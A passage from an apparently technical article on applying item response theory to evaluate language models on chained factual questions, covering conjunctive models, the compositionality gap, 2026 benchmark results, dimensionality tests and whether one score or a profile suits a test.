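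P = P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ, where Pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₖ − bₖ)))

A conjunctive model multiplies the chances of success at each step. For "In which city did Marie Antoinette's mother die?", P₁ is the chance that a language model identifies Maria Theresa, and P₂ is the chance that it knows where she died. If knowing both facts is not enough, a further factor represents the step of combining them, which can have its own ability and difficulty.

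Most IRT models with several abilities are compensatory, meaning they add the abilities, so strength in one offsets weakness in another. Suppose a question joins a fact about film to a fact about geography, both of difficulty 0. Under the conjunctive model, a language model with ability 2 in film and −2 in geography has a 10.5% chance of answering correctly, while one with ability 0 in both has a 25% chance. A compensatory model with equal weights would give both language models the same chance. The conjunctive model seems more realistic for chained facts, since knowing a lot about film does not help a language model name a city it has never learned.

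If one factual ability θ covers both hops, and both have difficulty 0, the chance of success is the square of the one-hop chance.

| Ability θ | One hop | Two hops | Log-odds for two hops | 1PL difficulty that gives the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.4% | −4.24 | 2.24 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 7.2% | −2.55 | 1.55 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 25% | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.88 | 70.7% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.88 |
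| 1 | 73.1% | 53.4% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 78% | 1.24 | 0.76 |

A model needs an ability of 0.88 to have an even chance of answering a two-hop question correctly when each fact has difficulty 0. With four such facts, it needs 1.66. But if one of the two facts is so well known that its difficulty is −3, and the other still has difficulty 0, the model needs only 0.09. The hardest fact can matter more than the number of hops, since a single fact of difficulty 2 is harder than a chain of four facts of difficulty 0. This may be one reason why path length predicted success so poorly in the medical questions built from graph paths.

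### What an ordinary fit gets wrong

Under the 1PL, the log-odds of success rise by one for each logit of ability. In the table they rise by 3.1 between abilities −2 and 0, and by 2.3 between 0 and 2. If p is the chance of success on one hop, the slope of the log-odds for k equally difficult hops is

k / (1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁻¹)

The slope is close to k for very weak models, where p is close to 0, and falls to about 1 for very strong models, where p is close to 1. A two-hop question therefore has a discrimination near 2 for weak models and near 1 for strong ones, but the 2PL allows each question only one value.

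The estimated difficulty therefore depends on the panel. If the evaluator fixes the scale with one-hop questions and then fits the 1PL to the two-hop question, its estimated difficulty will be 1.55 with a panel of models near ability −1 and 0.86 with a panel near 1. The weak panel's estimate predicts that a model of ability 2 will succeed 61% of the time, but the true rate is 78%. As models improve, two-hop questions will seem to get easier relative to one-hop questions even if the questions stay the same.

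School tests have a similar problem. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. DIF can be a sign of bias, but *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF in TIMSS* (Huang, Bolt and Lyu, 2024) shows that it can also come from fitting the wrong curve. TIMSS is an international test of school mathematics and science, and average ability differs widely between the countries that take it. If an item requires several steps, the 2PL curve that fits best in a country with low average ability differs from the one that fits best in a country with high average ability, so the item appears to favour one of them.

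Their remedy is to raise the 2PL probability to a power ξ for the suspect item:

P = [1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))]^ξ

With a = 1 and ξ = 2, this is exactly the curve for two equally difficult hops. In simulations and in TIMSS data from 2011 and 2019, the extra exponent substantially reduced the apparent DIF when the wrong curve was at least partly the cause. Huang, Bolt and Lyu try several fixed values of ξ because ξ is hard to estimate separately from b. For a graph test, the number of hops is an obvious first value to try, although it is exact only if the hops are equally difficult.

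The wrong curve can also distort measured progress. On tests that place several school years on one scale, pupils' gains often seem to slow as they get older. *Item Complexity* (Bolt and Liao, 2022) argues that a likely cause is the use of symmetric curves for questions with several steps. The same could happen with language models. On a test of only the two-hop questions in the table, the 1PL would give a gain of 3.1 logits for a model that moved from −2 to 0 on the one-hop scale, but only 2.3 for one that moved from 0 to 2. The 1PL would still fit these questions perfectly, because stretching the ability scale absorbs the error, so the distortion can be detected only if the test also includes one-hop questions.

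### Overlapping knowledge and shortcuts

The product P₁ · P₂ assumes that, among models of equal ability, those that know one fact are no more likely to know the other. Suppose 70% of such models know who Marie Antoinette's mother was and 80% know where Maria Theresa died. If the two are independent, 56% know both. If every model that knows the first fact also knows the second, 70% know both. A success rate of 56% on the two-hop question could mean that the facts are independent and models that know both always combine them correctly, or that 70% know both and combine them correctly 80% of the time. The success rates on the three questions would be the same in either case.

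Shortcuts instead raise success above what the rule predicts, since a model can answer correctly without knowing both facts. If a shortcut works 30% of the time when the chain fails, success rises from 1.4% to 31% at ability −2, from 25% to 48% at ability 0, and from 78% to 84% at ability 2. This resembles a guessing floor, so the 3PL can partly account for it.

But many shortcuts are learned associations, such as the one between Marie Antoinette and Vienna, and stronger models have probably learned more of them. Suppose the association behaves like a fact of difficulty 1, independent of the other two facts. The success rates become 6%, 45% and 94%, and the asymmetry reverses, with the log-odds rising by 2.5 in the lower half of the range and 2.9 in the upper half. A weaker shortcut could cancel the asymmetry and leave a curve that looks logistic, so a good 1PL fit is not evidence that models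 answer a question in one step.

### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Press and colleagues (2022) coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose hops it answers correctly on their own. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

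Small recent models still answer clearly fewer chained questions correctly than the product rule predicts. For *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 chains, including one that asks for the capital of Hamlet's country, and gave them to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model knew 19 or 20 of the 20 facts for each hop, so the product rule predicts about 19 correct chains. The models got between 11 and 14 right, depending on the model and the wording. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity and answer "Denmark".

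How often models combine facts they know varies widely with the type of bridge entity. After removing questions open to shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the best models did so about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. A test's average composition rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of bridge entities.

Even a filtered question might have appeared in a model's training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included the facts and two-hop questions for 450 chains, to teach the models the task, but only the separate facts for another 243. After training, the models recalled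 the separate facts almost perfectly. They did well on the 243 new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order in which a model retrieves facts does not seem to fully explain the low accuracy. A model processes a question through a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right half the time and accuracy would be around 50%, far above what Balesni and colleagues observed. They also forced one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

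But the models often succeeded when one of the two facts was real. After learning the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Models also succeeded when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document or prompt.

Two later experiments help explain the difference. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and included only some of them in text that combined two facts. For the other people, one model correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions but only 1% of two-hop questions, compared with the 94% that the product rule predicts for two hops. For people who had appeared in combined text, the best model correctly answered 78% of the two-hop questions held back from its final stage of training.

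Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models on symbolic facts and found that the second hop matters most. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in training chains, even when the first had not, but failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own. The Python example fits this pattern because its second hop is the real fact, which the model had probably seen in many contexts.

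These results make the composition step hard to describe with one ability per model and one difficulty per item. Two language models may know the same two facts when only one has seen the second fact used in a chain. Models would presumably have the most trouble chaining obscure facts, since fewer texts build on them. It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Karmim and colleagues used models with at most 774 million parameters, and they acknowledge that ordinary training text may bring related facts together often enough to replace deliberate exposure.

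### Results from 2026

Large models now combine real facts often enough for evaluators to check the product rule over several hops. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. The questions chain facts about ages at death, atomic numbers, US states and award winners. One two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

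The questions use well-known facts, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. If the other models know these facts about as well, nearly all the drop in accuracy on longer chains comes from combining facts. A two-hop question has one join between facts, and a three-hop question has two. If each join succeeded independently at the two-hop rate, Gemini 3 Pro would score 0.60², or 36%, on three hops, and Opus 4 would score 0.31², or about 10%. Both predictions are close to the results. By the same rule, Gemini 3 Pro would score 22% on four hops, but every model scored at or near chance, so joins seem to become harder in longer chains.

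Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5. That is only one pair of models, but it suggests that chaining facts without written reasoning does not always improve with general ability, so the conjunctive model may need a separate ability for it.

The success rate also depends on the prompt. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the test used a workaround and rejected any response that returned reasoning. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning still inflated its score.

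Models have since improved. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The question length at which frontier models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The benchmarks include mathematics and coding, so the trend is not specific to chained facts.

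GPT-6 Astra seems to be well above that trend. To check whether this was only because it had seen the benchmark questions before, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, wrote 24 new prompts and gave each one to Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with no reasoning allowed. Astra was never worse than Sol. Four of the prompts use the same chain of facts at different lengths. To answer the shortest, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer ones replace "Belgrade" with a description, which adds steps to the start of the chain.

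| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The last step adds a fact that Astra almost certainly knows, yet accuracy falls from 62% to 20%. The product rule with facts alone predicts almost no change. This is a single question, and the repeated attempts measure only how reliably Astra answers it, but the drop is too large to be sampling noise. A chain's difficulty can evidently depend on its length even when the added fact is easy.

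Subramani suspects that Astra gains from a looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once, giving the model another chance to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained small models and found that a looped version could combine facts it had only seen separately, which supports the idea that looping can help. If Subramani is right, a panel that mixes looped and ordinary models will contain two groups that perform differently on multi-hop questions even when their factual ability is equal.

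### What changes when models write out their reasoning

When a model writes down the intermediate answer, such as "Maria Theresa", it turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions and avoids most of the accuracy loss from combining facts. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of the January 2026 questions, a set that includes four-hop questions. Combining three facts, each recalled correctly 99.7% of the time, would give 99.1% accuracy, so a loss of perhaps two points remains.

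Failures can be more common when the facts come from supplied documents. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two documents, sometimes in different languages, and asked it a question that required both. They also asked about each step separately. In up to 18% of the cases where the model got the two-document question wrong, it had answered both separate questions correctly.

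That percentage is a share of all wrong answers, whereas the compositionality gap is a share of the questions for which the model knows both hops. Suppose a model knows both hops for 60 of 100 questions, fails to combine them for 6 of those, and gets the other 40 questions wrong. Its compositionality gap is 6 out of 60, or 10%, but the failures make up 6 of its 46 wrong answers, or 13%. A model that knows less would have a lower share of wrong answers from failed combinations, even if it combined facts no better.

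Telling the model to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. When Meng and colleagues also gave it the intermediate questions, the average overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 7% to 40% on the failed cases. Writing out reasoning therefore helps most when the model finds the right steps. Closed-book questions also require the model to recall facts, so these percentages do not apply to them directly.

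Up to 33% of the right answers came from a model that had failed the separate question about the bridge entity. The document with the bridging fact still contributed at least a third of the measured influence on the answer, so the model was apparently using information it could not state when asked directly, rather than taking a shortcut.

For a test of factual knowledge, it seems best to let every model write out its reasoning, because the chance of a correct answer is then closer to the product of the chances of getting each hop right. Written reasoning should not be allowed in a test of how well models combine facts. The two settings need separate calibrations because the difference in difficulty between them varies from item to item, so adding a constant to every item's difficulty will not convert one calibration into the other.

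### Measuring the composition step

To measure composition, the evaluator asks each language model three questions: who Marie Antoinette's mother was, where Maria Theresa died, and where Marie Antoinette's mother died. Each needs its own conversation, because a model that has just named Maria Theresa has the bridge entity in front of it. Let κ be the chance of answering the two-hop question when both hops are right, and r the chance when at least one is wrong. Then

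P = κ · P₁P₂ + r · (1 − P₁P₂)

Embretson and Yang, who call these parameters a and g, estimate them by counting. If both hops are right in 100 cases and the two-hop answer is right in 70 of those, the estimate of κ is 0.70. The estimate of r is the share of correct two-hop answers among cases where at least one hop is wrong, and it includes lucky guesses as well as shortcuts.

The counts can mislead if recall varies between attempts. Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 people answering 15 items, with the chance of success on each whole item exactly equal to the product of its two steps. There was no composition step and no shortcut, but the estimates were 0.64 for κ and 0.29 for r, because the simulation drew the three answers separately. A person could therefore pass a step in one question and fail the same step in another. If a language model likewise recalls each of two facts on 80% of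 attempts and combines them perfectly, it will answer the two-hop question correctly 64% of the time, whether or not it got the separate questions right. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that it fails to combine facts 36% of the time. Asking each hop several times, and estimating κ only from facts that the model always recalls, largely avoids this error.

Grading errors also lower κ, because a correct answer that is wrongly rejected is counted as a failure to combine the facts. The estimate uses only models that know both facts, so the sample is often small. If 18 of 30 models know both facts and κ is 0.7, its standard error for that item is 0.11. Pooling items with the same type of bridge entity, such as countries or years, gives a more precise estimate without mixing the types.

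The two-hop answers alone are enough to estimate the separate abilities, though less accurately. In the same simulation, these estimates correlated with the true abilities at 0.82, compared with 0.91 for estimates from the separate steps and 0.93 for estimates from all the answers. The simulation used 2,000 simulated people whose two abilities were unrelated. A panel of 30 to 100 language models, whose knowledge of different facts tends to rise together, would probably be too small for this method.

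If a test asks about each hop separately as well as asking the two-hop question, the answers are not independent, because the two-hop question relies on the same facts. If 70% of models at a given ability know the first fact, 80% know the second and all of them combine facts perfectly, the total score on the three questions varies 1.9 times as much as it would if the answers were independent. Counting all three as independent questions when estimating ability would make the true standard error 38% larger than the calculated one.

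Embretson and Yang describe another design, which measures the steps and the whole task on different items. This avoids repeating a fact, but the evaluator has to predict each model's success on the hops from fitted curves and cannot check whether it knew the facts involved. A simpler solution for a graph test is to ask all three questions and count only the two separate hops towards factual ability. These hops share an entity but no fact, and the two-hop answer can still be used to estimate κ.

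## Testing whether one ability is enough

Suppose language model A answers 80% of single-hop questions and 40% of two-hop questions correctly, while model B answers 65% and 55%. Their overall scores depend on the mix of questions:

| Share of single-hop questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 52% | 58% |

An evaluator could make either language model the winner by changing the proportions of the two kinds of question. IRT with a single ability cannot fix this, because the chance of success on every item rises with θ in the 1PL, the 2PL with positive discriminations, and even the conjunctive model with one θ. The language model with the higher ability therefore has the higher expected score on both kinds of question, so no pair of abilities fits these results.

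Sampling noise can also produce a reversal. If both models answer 150 independent questions of each kind, A's lead on single-hop questions is about 3.0 standard errors and B's lead on two-hop questions is about 2.6. With 50 of each, the same leads are only about 1.7 and 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

### What else could separate the models

Skill at combining facts is a strong candidate for a second ability, at least when models cannot write out their reasoning. In that setting, Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Knowledge of a particular subject is another candidate, since two models can know the same number of facts overall while one knows more about film and the other more about geography.

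Language also affects which questions are harder than others. Dhar and colleagues compared the difficulties of the same school mathematics questions in different translations. The rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they traced the remaining differences to particular questions, so subtracting a constant for each language would not put translated questions on one scale.

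Recency can also look like an ability. A model whose training data ends in 2024 cannot know who won an election in 2026, however much else it knows, so questions about recent events partly measure when the model's training data ends.

A model's willingness to abstain can raise or lower its score, depending on how the test counts refusals. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 16 benchmarks by the non-profit research institute Ai2, includes a test of dangerous knowledge that rewards a model for refusing or failing to answer. Scores on that test correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning.

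The evaluator can mostly remove the effects of language, recency and abstention by using one language, setting a cut-off date for facts and telling every model to give its best guess. Subject and chaining are harder to remove because the test is usually meant to cover them.

### Counting dimensions with parallel analysis

Parallel analysis estimates how many dimensions the answers contain. The analyst computes the correlation between every pair of items across the panel, then the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the items' variance lies along one dimension. The analyst then shuffles each item's answers among the models, which leaves only chance correlations between items but keeps each item's success rate, and computes the eigenvalues again. After many shuffles, the analyst counts only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all the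 corresponding shuffled ones.

Tetrachoric correlations are better than ordinary correlations for right-or-wrong answers. Ordinary correlations shrink when two items differ in difficulty, which can create a false dimension that separates easy items from hard ones.

The first eigenvalue of the item correlation matrix can be large even when the items depend on more than one ability. Suppose half of 100 items depend on one ability and half on another, and the two abilities correlate at 0.8. If items on the same ability correlate at 0.5, items on different abilities correlate at 0.4. The first two eigenvalues are then 45.5 and 5.5, and all the others are 0.5. The first is about eight times the second, which many analysts would take as a sign of one ability, even though 36% of the variance in each ability is unrelated to the other.

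Parallel analysis can miss the second ability if the panel is small. With 1,000 independent models, the second eigenvalue of shuffled answers is about 1.7, so an observed value of 5.5 stands out. With 30 models, the shuffled value is about 7, and the second ability could easily go unnoticed. A large panel can also reveal small dimensions that arise only because some items share facts. Using one item from each shared-fact group avoids this.

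*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* applies related diagnostics to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The first component explained 64% of the variance in high school psychology but only 21% in high school mathematics. Results also differed between two subjects that rely heavily on general knowledge. The first component explained 61% of the variance in "miscellaneous" and was 10.6 times as large as the second, while in "global facts" it explained 29% and was 2.3 times as large.

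A weak first component can occur even when the items measure only one ability. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that success on them had no positive relation to the estimated ability. Guessing on very hard questions could produce this result without a second ability.

The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the type of data. For nearly all the models in this analysis, the data were the probabilities they gave to the right option, not just right-or-wrong answers. In a simulation with one true ability, the first component explained all the variance in such probabilities but only 49% of the variance in right-or-wrong answers. A figure near 49% in a response matrix of 1s and 0s may therefore be as high as a single ability can produce. The MMLU diagnostics treat each subject separately, so they cannot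 show whether one ability covers several subjects.

### Why a first factor can dominate

Language models' scores on different tests usually rise together. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. But a common factor could arise because some models are bigger than others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard results appears to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns fitted a model in which size influences several abilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved on indices that penalise complexity.

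This makes the result of a dimensionality test depend on the panel. Suppose each of two abilities is the sum of a shared part, which grows with size and training, and an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The abilities correlate at 0.9 if the shared part has a standard deviation of 3 logits across the panel, but at only 0.5 if that standard deviation is 1 logit.

A good calibration panel includes weak, middling and strong models, but this mix also makes different abilities look most alike. The leading models, which people most want to compare, are closer in size and training, so different abilities may be much less correlated among them. The evaluator should therefore repeat the tests on the stronger half of the panel, although the smaller sample makes the results less precise.

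Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that none of the items require. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models a spatial memory task, in which GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the images came with text. A general factor from text benchmarks would not reveal that weakness with images. Similarly, a test with only single-hop questions cannot show whether chaining facts is a separate ability.

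### Comparing one factor with a bifactor model

A bifactor model gives every language model a general ability and a specific ability for each group of items. For model i and item j in group k, the log-odds of a right answer are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ₀ · θᵢ₀ + aⱼₖ · θᵢₖ − bⱼ

where θᵢ₀ is the general ability, θᵢₖ is the specific one, and the two discriminations set how much the item depends on each. In a graph test, the groups could be single-hop and multi-hop questions, or different subjects. If the specific abilities add little, one ability is enough.

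Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six ability structures on their data from more than 4,000 leaderboard models. They measured fit with RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) and prediction with AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that the fitted model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC on held-out answers (higher is better) |
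|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General ability acting through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor, unrelated specific abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor, correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Treating the benchmarks as unrelated gave the worst fit, which suggests the general ability is needed. It was not enough alone, since adding specific abilities raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.95. The most flexible structure fitted best but predicted poorly, a typical sign of overfitting. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues preferred the bifactor model with unrelated specific abilities.

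A better fit does not show that the analyst has grouped the items correctly. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, flexible structures could still fit well. An evaluator comparing one-hop and two-hop questions should therefore shuffle the hop labels, refit the bifactor model, and check that the true labels improve the fit more than the shuffled ones do.

The results also suggest that knowledge is partly separate from general ability. A tenfold increase in a model's parameters raised the general ability by 1.05 units and the specific ability for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by another 0.52. The other specific abilities hardly changed with size. But the 0.52 estimate was much less stable than the 1.05 estimate, and MMLU-Pro also requires reasoning, so this is only suggestive evidence about factual recall.

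When models were ranked by estimated general ability instead of leaderboard average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Not all of that change comes from separating the abilities, because the estimates also adjust for who submitted a model and how it was trained.

#### How much of the total score is general

Two coefficients show how far the extra abilities affect a total score. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025), a study of a questionnaire about physics departments, explains both. Omega-total (ωₜ) is the share of the score's variance that comes from all the modelled abilities, and omega-hierarchical (ωₕ) is the share that comes from the general one alone:

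ωₕ = (Σⱼ gⱼ)² / Var(total score)

where gⱼ is the item's loading on the general ability, meaning its correlation with that ability.

Suppose a test has 20 one-hop and 20 two-hop items, each with a loading of 0.6 on the general ability and 0.4 on a specific one. Then ωₜ is 0.97, so the total score is very reliable, and ωₕ is 0.80, so the score mostly reflects the general ability. But true performance on one-hop items correlates at only 0.69 with true performance on two-hop items, so many pairs of models would rank in the opposite order on the two kinds of item. A high ωₕ therefore supports using the total score as a summary, but does not show that the two kinds of item are interchangeable.

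Deleting items can also make a test appear to measure only one ability. In the earlier example, a cut-off removes the ten items that depend on a second ability, and a one-factor model then fits the other 90 perfectly. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue expect a single ability to dominate language models' results because all these models learn to predict text. But if an evaluator assumes one ability and deletes every item that doesn't fit, the remaining items cannot provide independent evidence for that assumption.

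Small panels also make a bifactor model hard to fit. The model has an extra discrimination parameter for every item, which is unrealistic to estimate with 30 language models, so most evaluators will have to rely on simpler checks.

### Predicting hidden answers

The evaluator can also hide some entries of the response matrix, fit models with one and two abilities to the rest, and compare their predictions for the hidden entries. A second ability that fits only noise should make these predictions worse. The comparison also shows how much a second ability helps.

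Paquin and Jain did this for MMLU, with one ability for STEM subjects and another for the rest. The model with two abilities predicted the hidden 5% of answers better than the model with one, by 8.2 standard errors, but the improvement was tiny. The log-likelihood rose by 243.6 over about 700,000 answers, which increases the geometric mean probability of the observed answers by about 0.035%. The two abilities had an estimated correlation of 0.965.

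The practical consequences were also modest for most models. Choosing the top 50 models by overall score missed 22% of the top 50 in STEM. Random sets of items of the same size missed 14.4%, but random groups of whole subjects missed 22.4%, so the STEM result is not unusual for a group of subjects. Some models were exceptions, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects.

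The audit is weaker evidence about recall and reasoning, although Paquin and Jain interpret the two groups of subjects partly in those terms. They acknowledge that college biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall, while formal logic, a non-STEM subject, requires reasoning. Mixing the two skills within each group would make the groups look more alike than the skills are. The models in their panel also ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range can raise the correlation. If the correlation of 0.965 comes from a shared part plus two unrelated parts, halving the spread of the shared part would lower it to 0.87, and quartering the spread would lower it to 0.63.

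*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives stronger evidence against a single ability. It covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In a subset of 100 models, adding the distance between each model and item in a shared space raised the average predicted probability of hidden answers by about 2.2%. The baseline already had separate terms for each task and correct answer, so the gain is not simply due to models being better at some tasks than others.

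In one pair of models, a Phi model answered 3,253 items correctly and a DeepSeek model answered 3,239, and exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. This disagreement doesn't prove that the models have different abilities. Each answer is partly a matter of chance, and two models of equal ability would disagree about as often if item difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.3 logits. Results by task are more convincing. Phi answered 92% of the questions on adjective order correctly and DeepSeek 56%, while on geometric shapes Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%. With 250 questions in a task, chance cannot explain such a large reversal.

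Some of the extra structure in BBH comes from answer habits. On a task called Web of Lies, the model BgGPT answered all 122 "Yes" items correctly and all 128 "No" items incorrectly. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had exactly the opposite results. The simplest explanation is that each model always gave the same answer. If a graph test included yes-or-no questions, this habit could look like a kind of knowledge in a factor analysis.

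Correcting statistically for habits such as preferring certain option labels may not restore a fair ranking. In a separate experiment, 17 models were ranked once by scoring option labels and once by scoring option text, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. Adjusting for label preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88. Open questions with short answers avoid the problem because they have no options to choose from.

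BenchMIRT, an IRT model with two abilities, was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a language model would answer a hidden question correctly. A simpler method was right 70% of the time, but it ignored differences in difficulty by assuming that a language model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. An IRT model with one ability would also use those differences, and might achieve much of the nine-point gain. Showing what the second ability adds would require comparing BenchMIRT with a one-ability model.

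Ai2 found that the two abilities corresponded to safety and general reasoning, and that MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.97 with general reasoning. This does not mean that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, because ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and Ai2 notes that a different mix could produce different dimensions.

### Estimating one-hop and multi-hop ability separately

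The most direct check for a graph test is to calibrate the one-hop and multi-hop items separately, then compare each model's two ability estimates. This needs fewer parameters than a bifactor model and addresses the distinction that matters for models A and B.

Measurement error lowers the correlation between the two estimates, so the evaluator should correct for it:

r_true = r_observed / √(R₁ · R₂)

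where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities, meaning the share of variance in each set of estimates that isn't error. An observed correlation of 0.85 with reliabilities of 0.9 becomes 0.94. Even without that correction, a small panel leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.95.

The one-hop and multi-hop items should use different facts. If they share facts, a model that knows those facts will do well on both sets, which makes the two abilities look more alike than they are.

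Plotting each language model's two-hop performance against its one-hop ability is useful before computing any correlation. Under the conjunctive model, this relationship is a rising curve even when a single ability determines both. If the language models lie close to one rising curve, the results are consistent with one ability, whatever the curve's shape. If they scatter around it by more than their standard errors allow, they differ in some other way. Curvature alone lowers an ordinary correlation but not a rank correlation.

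This check can still miss other dimensions. Two models may lie on the same curve even though one knows more about film and the other knows more about geography. The evaluator can repeat the comparison for each subject, using enough items that the estimates are not mostly noise.

### Do results from mixed benchmarks apply to factual questions?

In one respect, mixed benchmarks probably overstate how many abilities a graph test measures. They combine different formats and scoring rules, so some of their specific abilities concern things like following instructions. In the leaderboard study by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, the specific ability for an instruction-following benchmark depended strongly on whether a model used a chat template and hardly at all on its size. A graph test with one prompt, short answers and one grader should have less of this variation.

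These studies may understate it in other respects. None used closed-book questions made by chaining facts from a graph. Ai2 used models released by March 2025, and the leaderboards contain mostly older open models. The leading models of 2026 differ greatly in how well they chain facts without written reasoning, and that difference may be partly independent of how many facts they know.

One ability will probably explain much of the results on one-hop questions in a single language. It will probably also explain results on multi-hop questions fairly well when models can write out their reasoning. When they can't, the evaluator should assume that multi-hop questions require a separate ability until the data show otherwise. These predictions are based on related evidence, and any particular set of questions could prove them wrong.

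### One score or a profile

A single score is easy to use and more precise than separate scores for parts of the test. With 300 items whose difficulty equals the model's ability, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.12 logits. If the evaluator splits them into 150 one-hop and 150 two-hop items, the standard error is 0.16 for each ability estimate and 0.23 for the difference between them. On a short test, a model's apparent strengths and weaknesses can therefore be just noise. A plain average can also predict well. Ai2 found that average benchmark scores were slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly hidden questions.

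Averaging scores does not require the items to measure a single ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) distinguishes two views of a test. The first view treats the items as a representative sample of everything the test is about, while the second holds that an underlying trait causes the answers. Federiakin objects to the first view because a broad quality such as mathematical reasoning has infinitely many aspects, and no set of questions can represent them all.

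That objection is weaker for a graph. If a program draws questions from a fixed graph by a fixed procedure, the graph and procedure define the whole population of questions. Average accuracy on a random sample then estimates accuracy on that population, however many abilities the questions test. But the average applies only to that mix of questions. Comparing results from a test that is 70% one-hop questions with results from one that is 30% one-hop requires assumptions about abilities, and a single IRT scale can fail in such comparisons.

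A profile is useful because people use language models for different purposes. Someone who needs quick answers to simple factual questions would prefer model A, while someone whose questions combine facts would prefer B. Neither person can tell which model to choose from a score of 60% for both, and more testing with the same mix of questions would not help.

The evaluator can choose between them by finding the mix at which two models tie. If A leads by d₁ points on one-hop questions and B leads by d₂ points on two-hop questions, they tie when the share of one-hop questions is

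w = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

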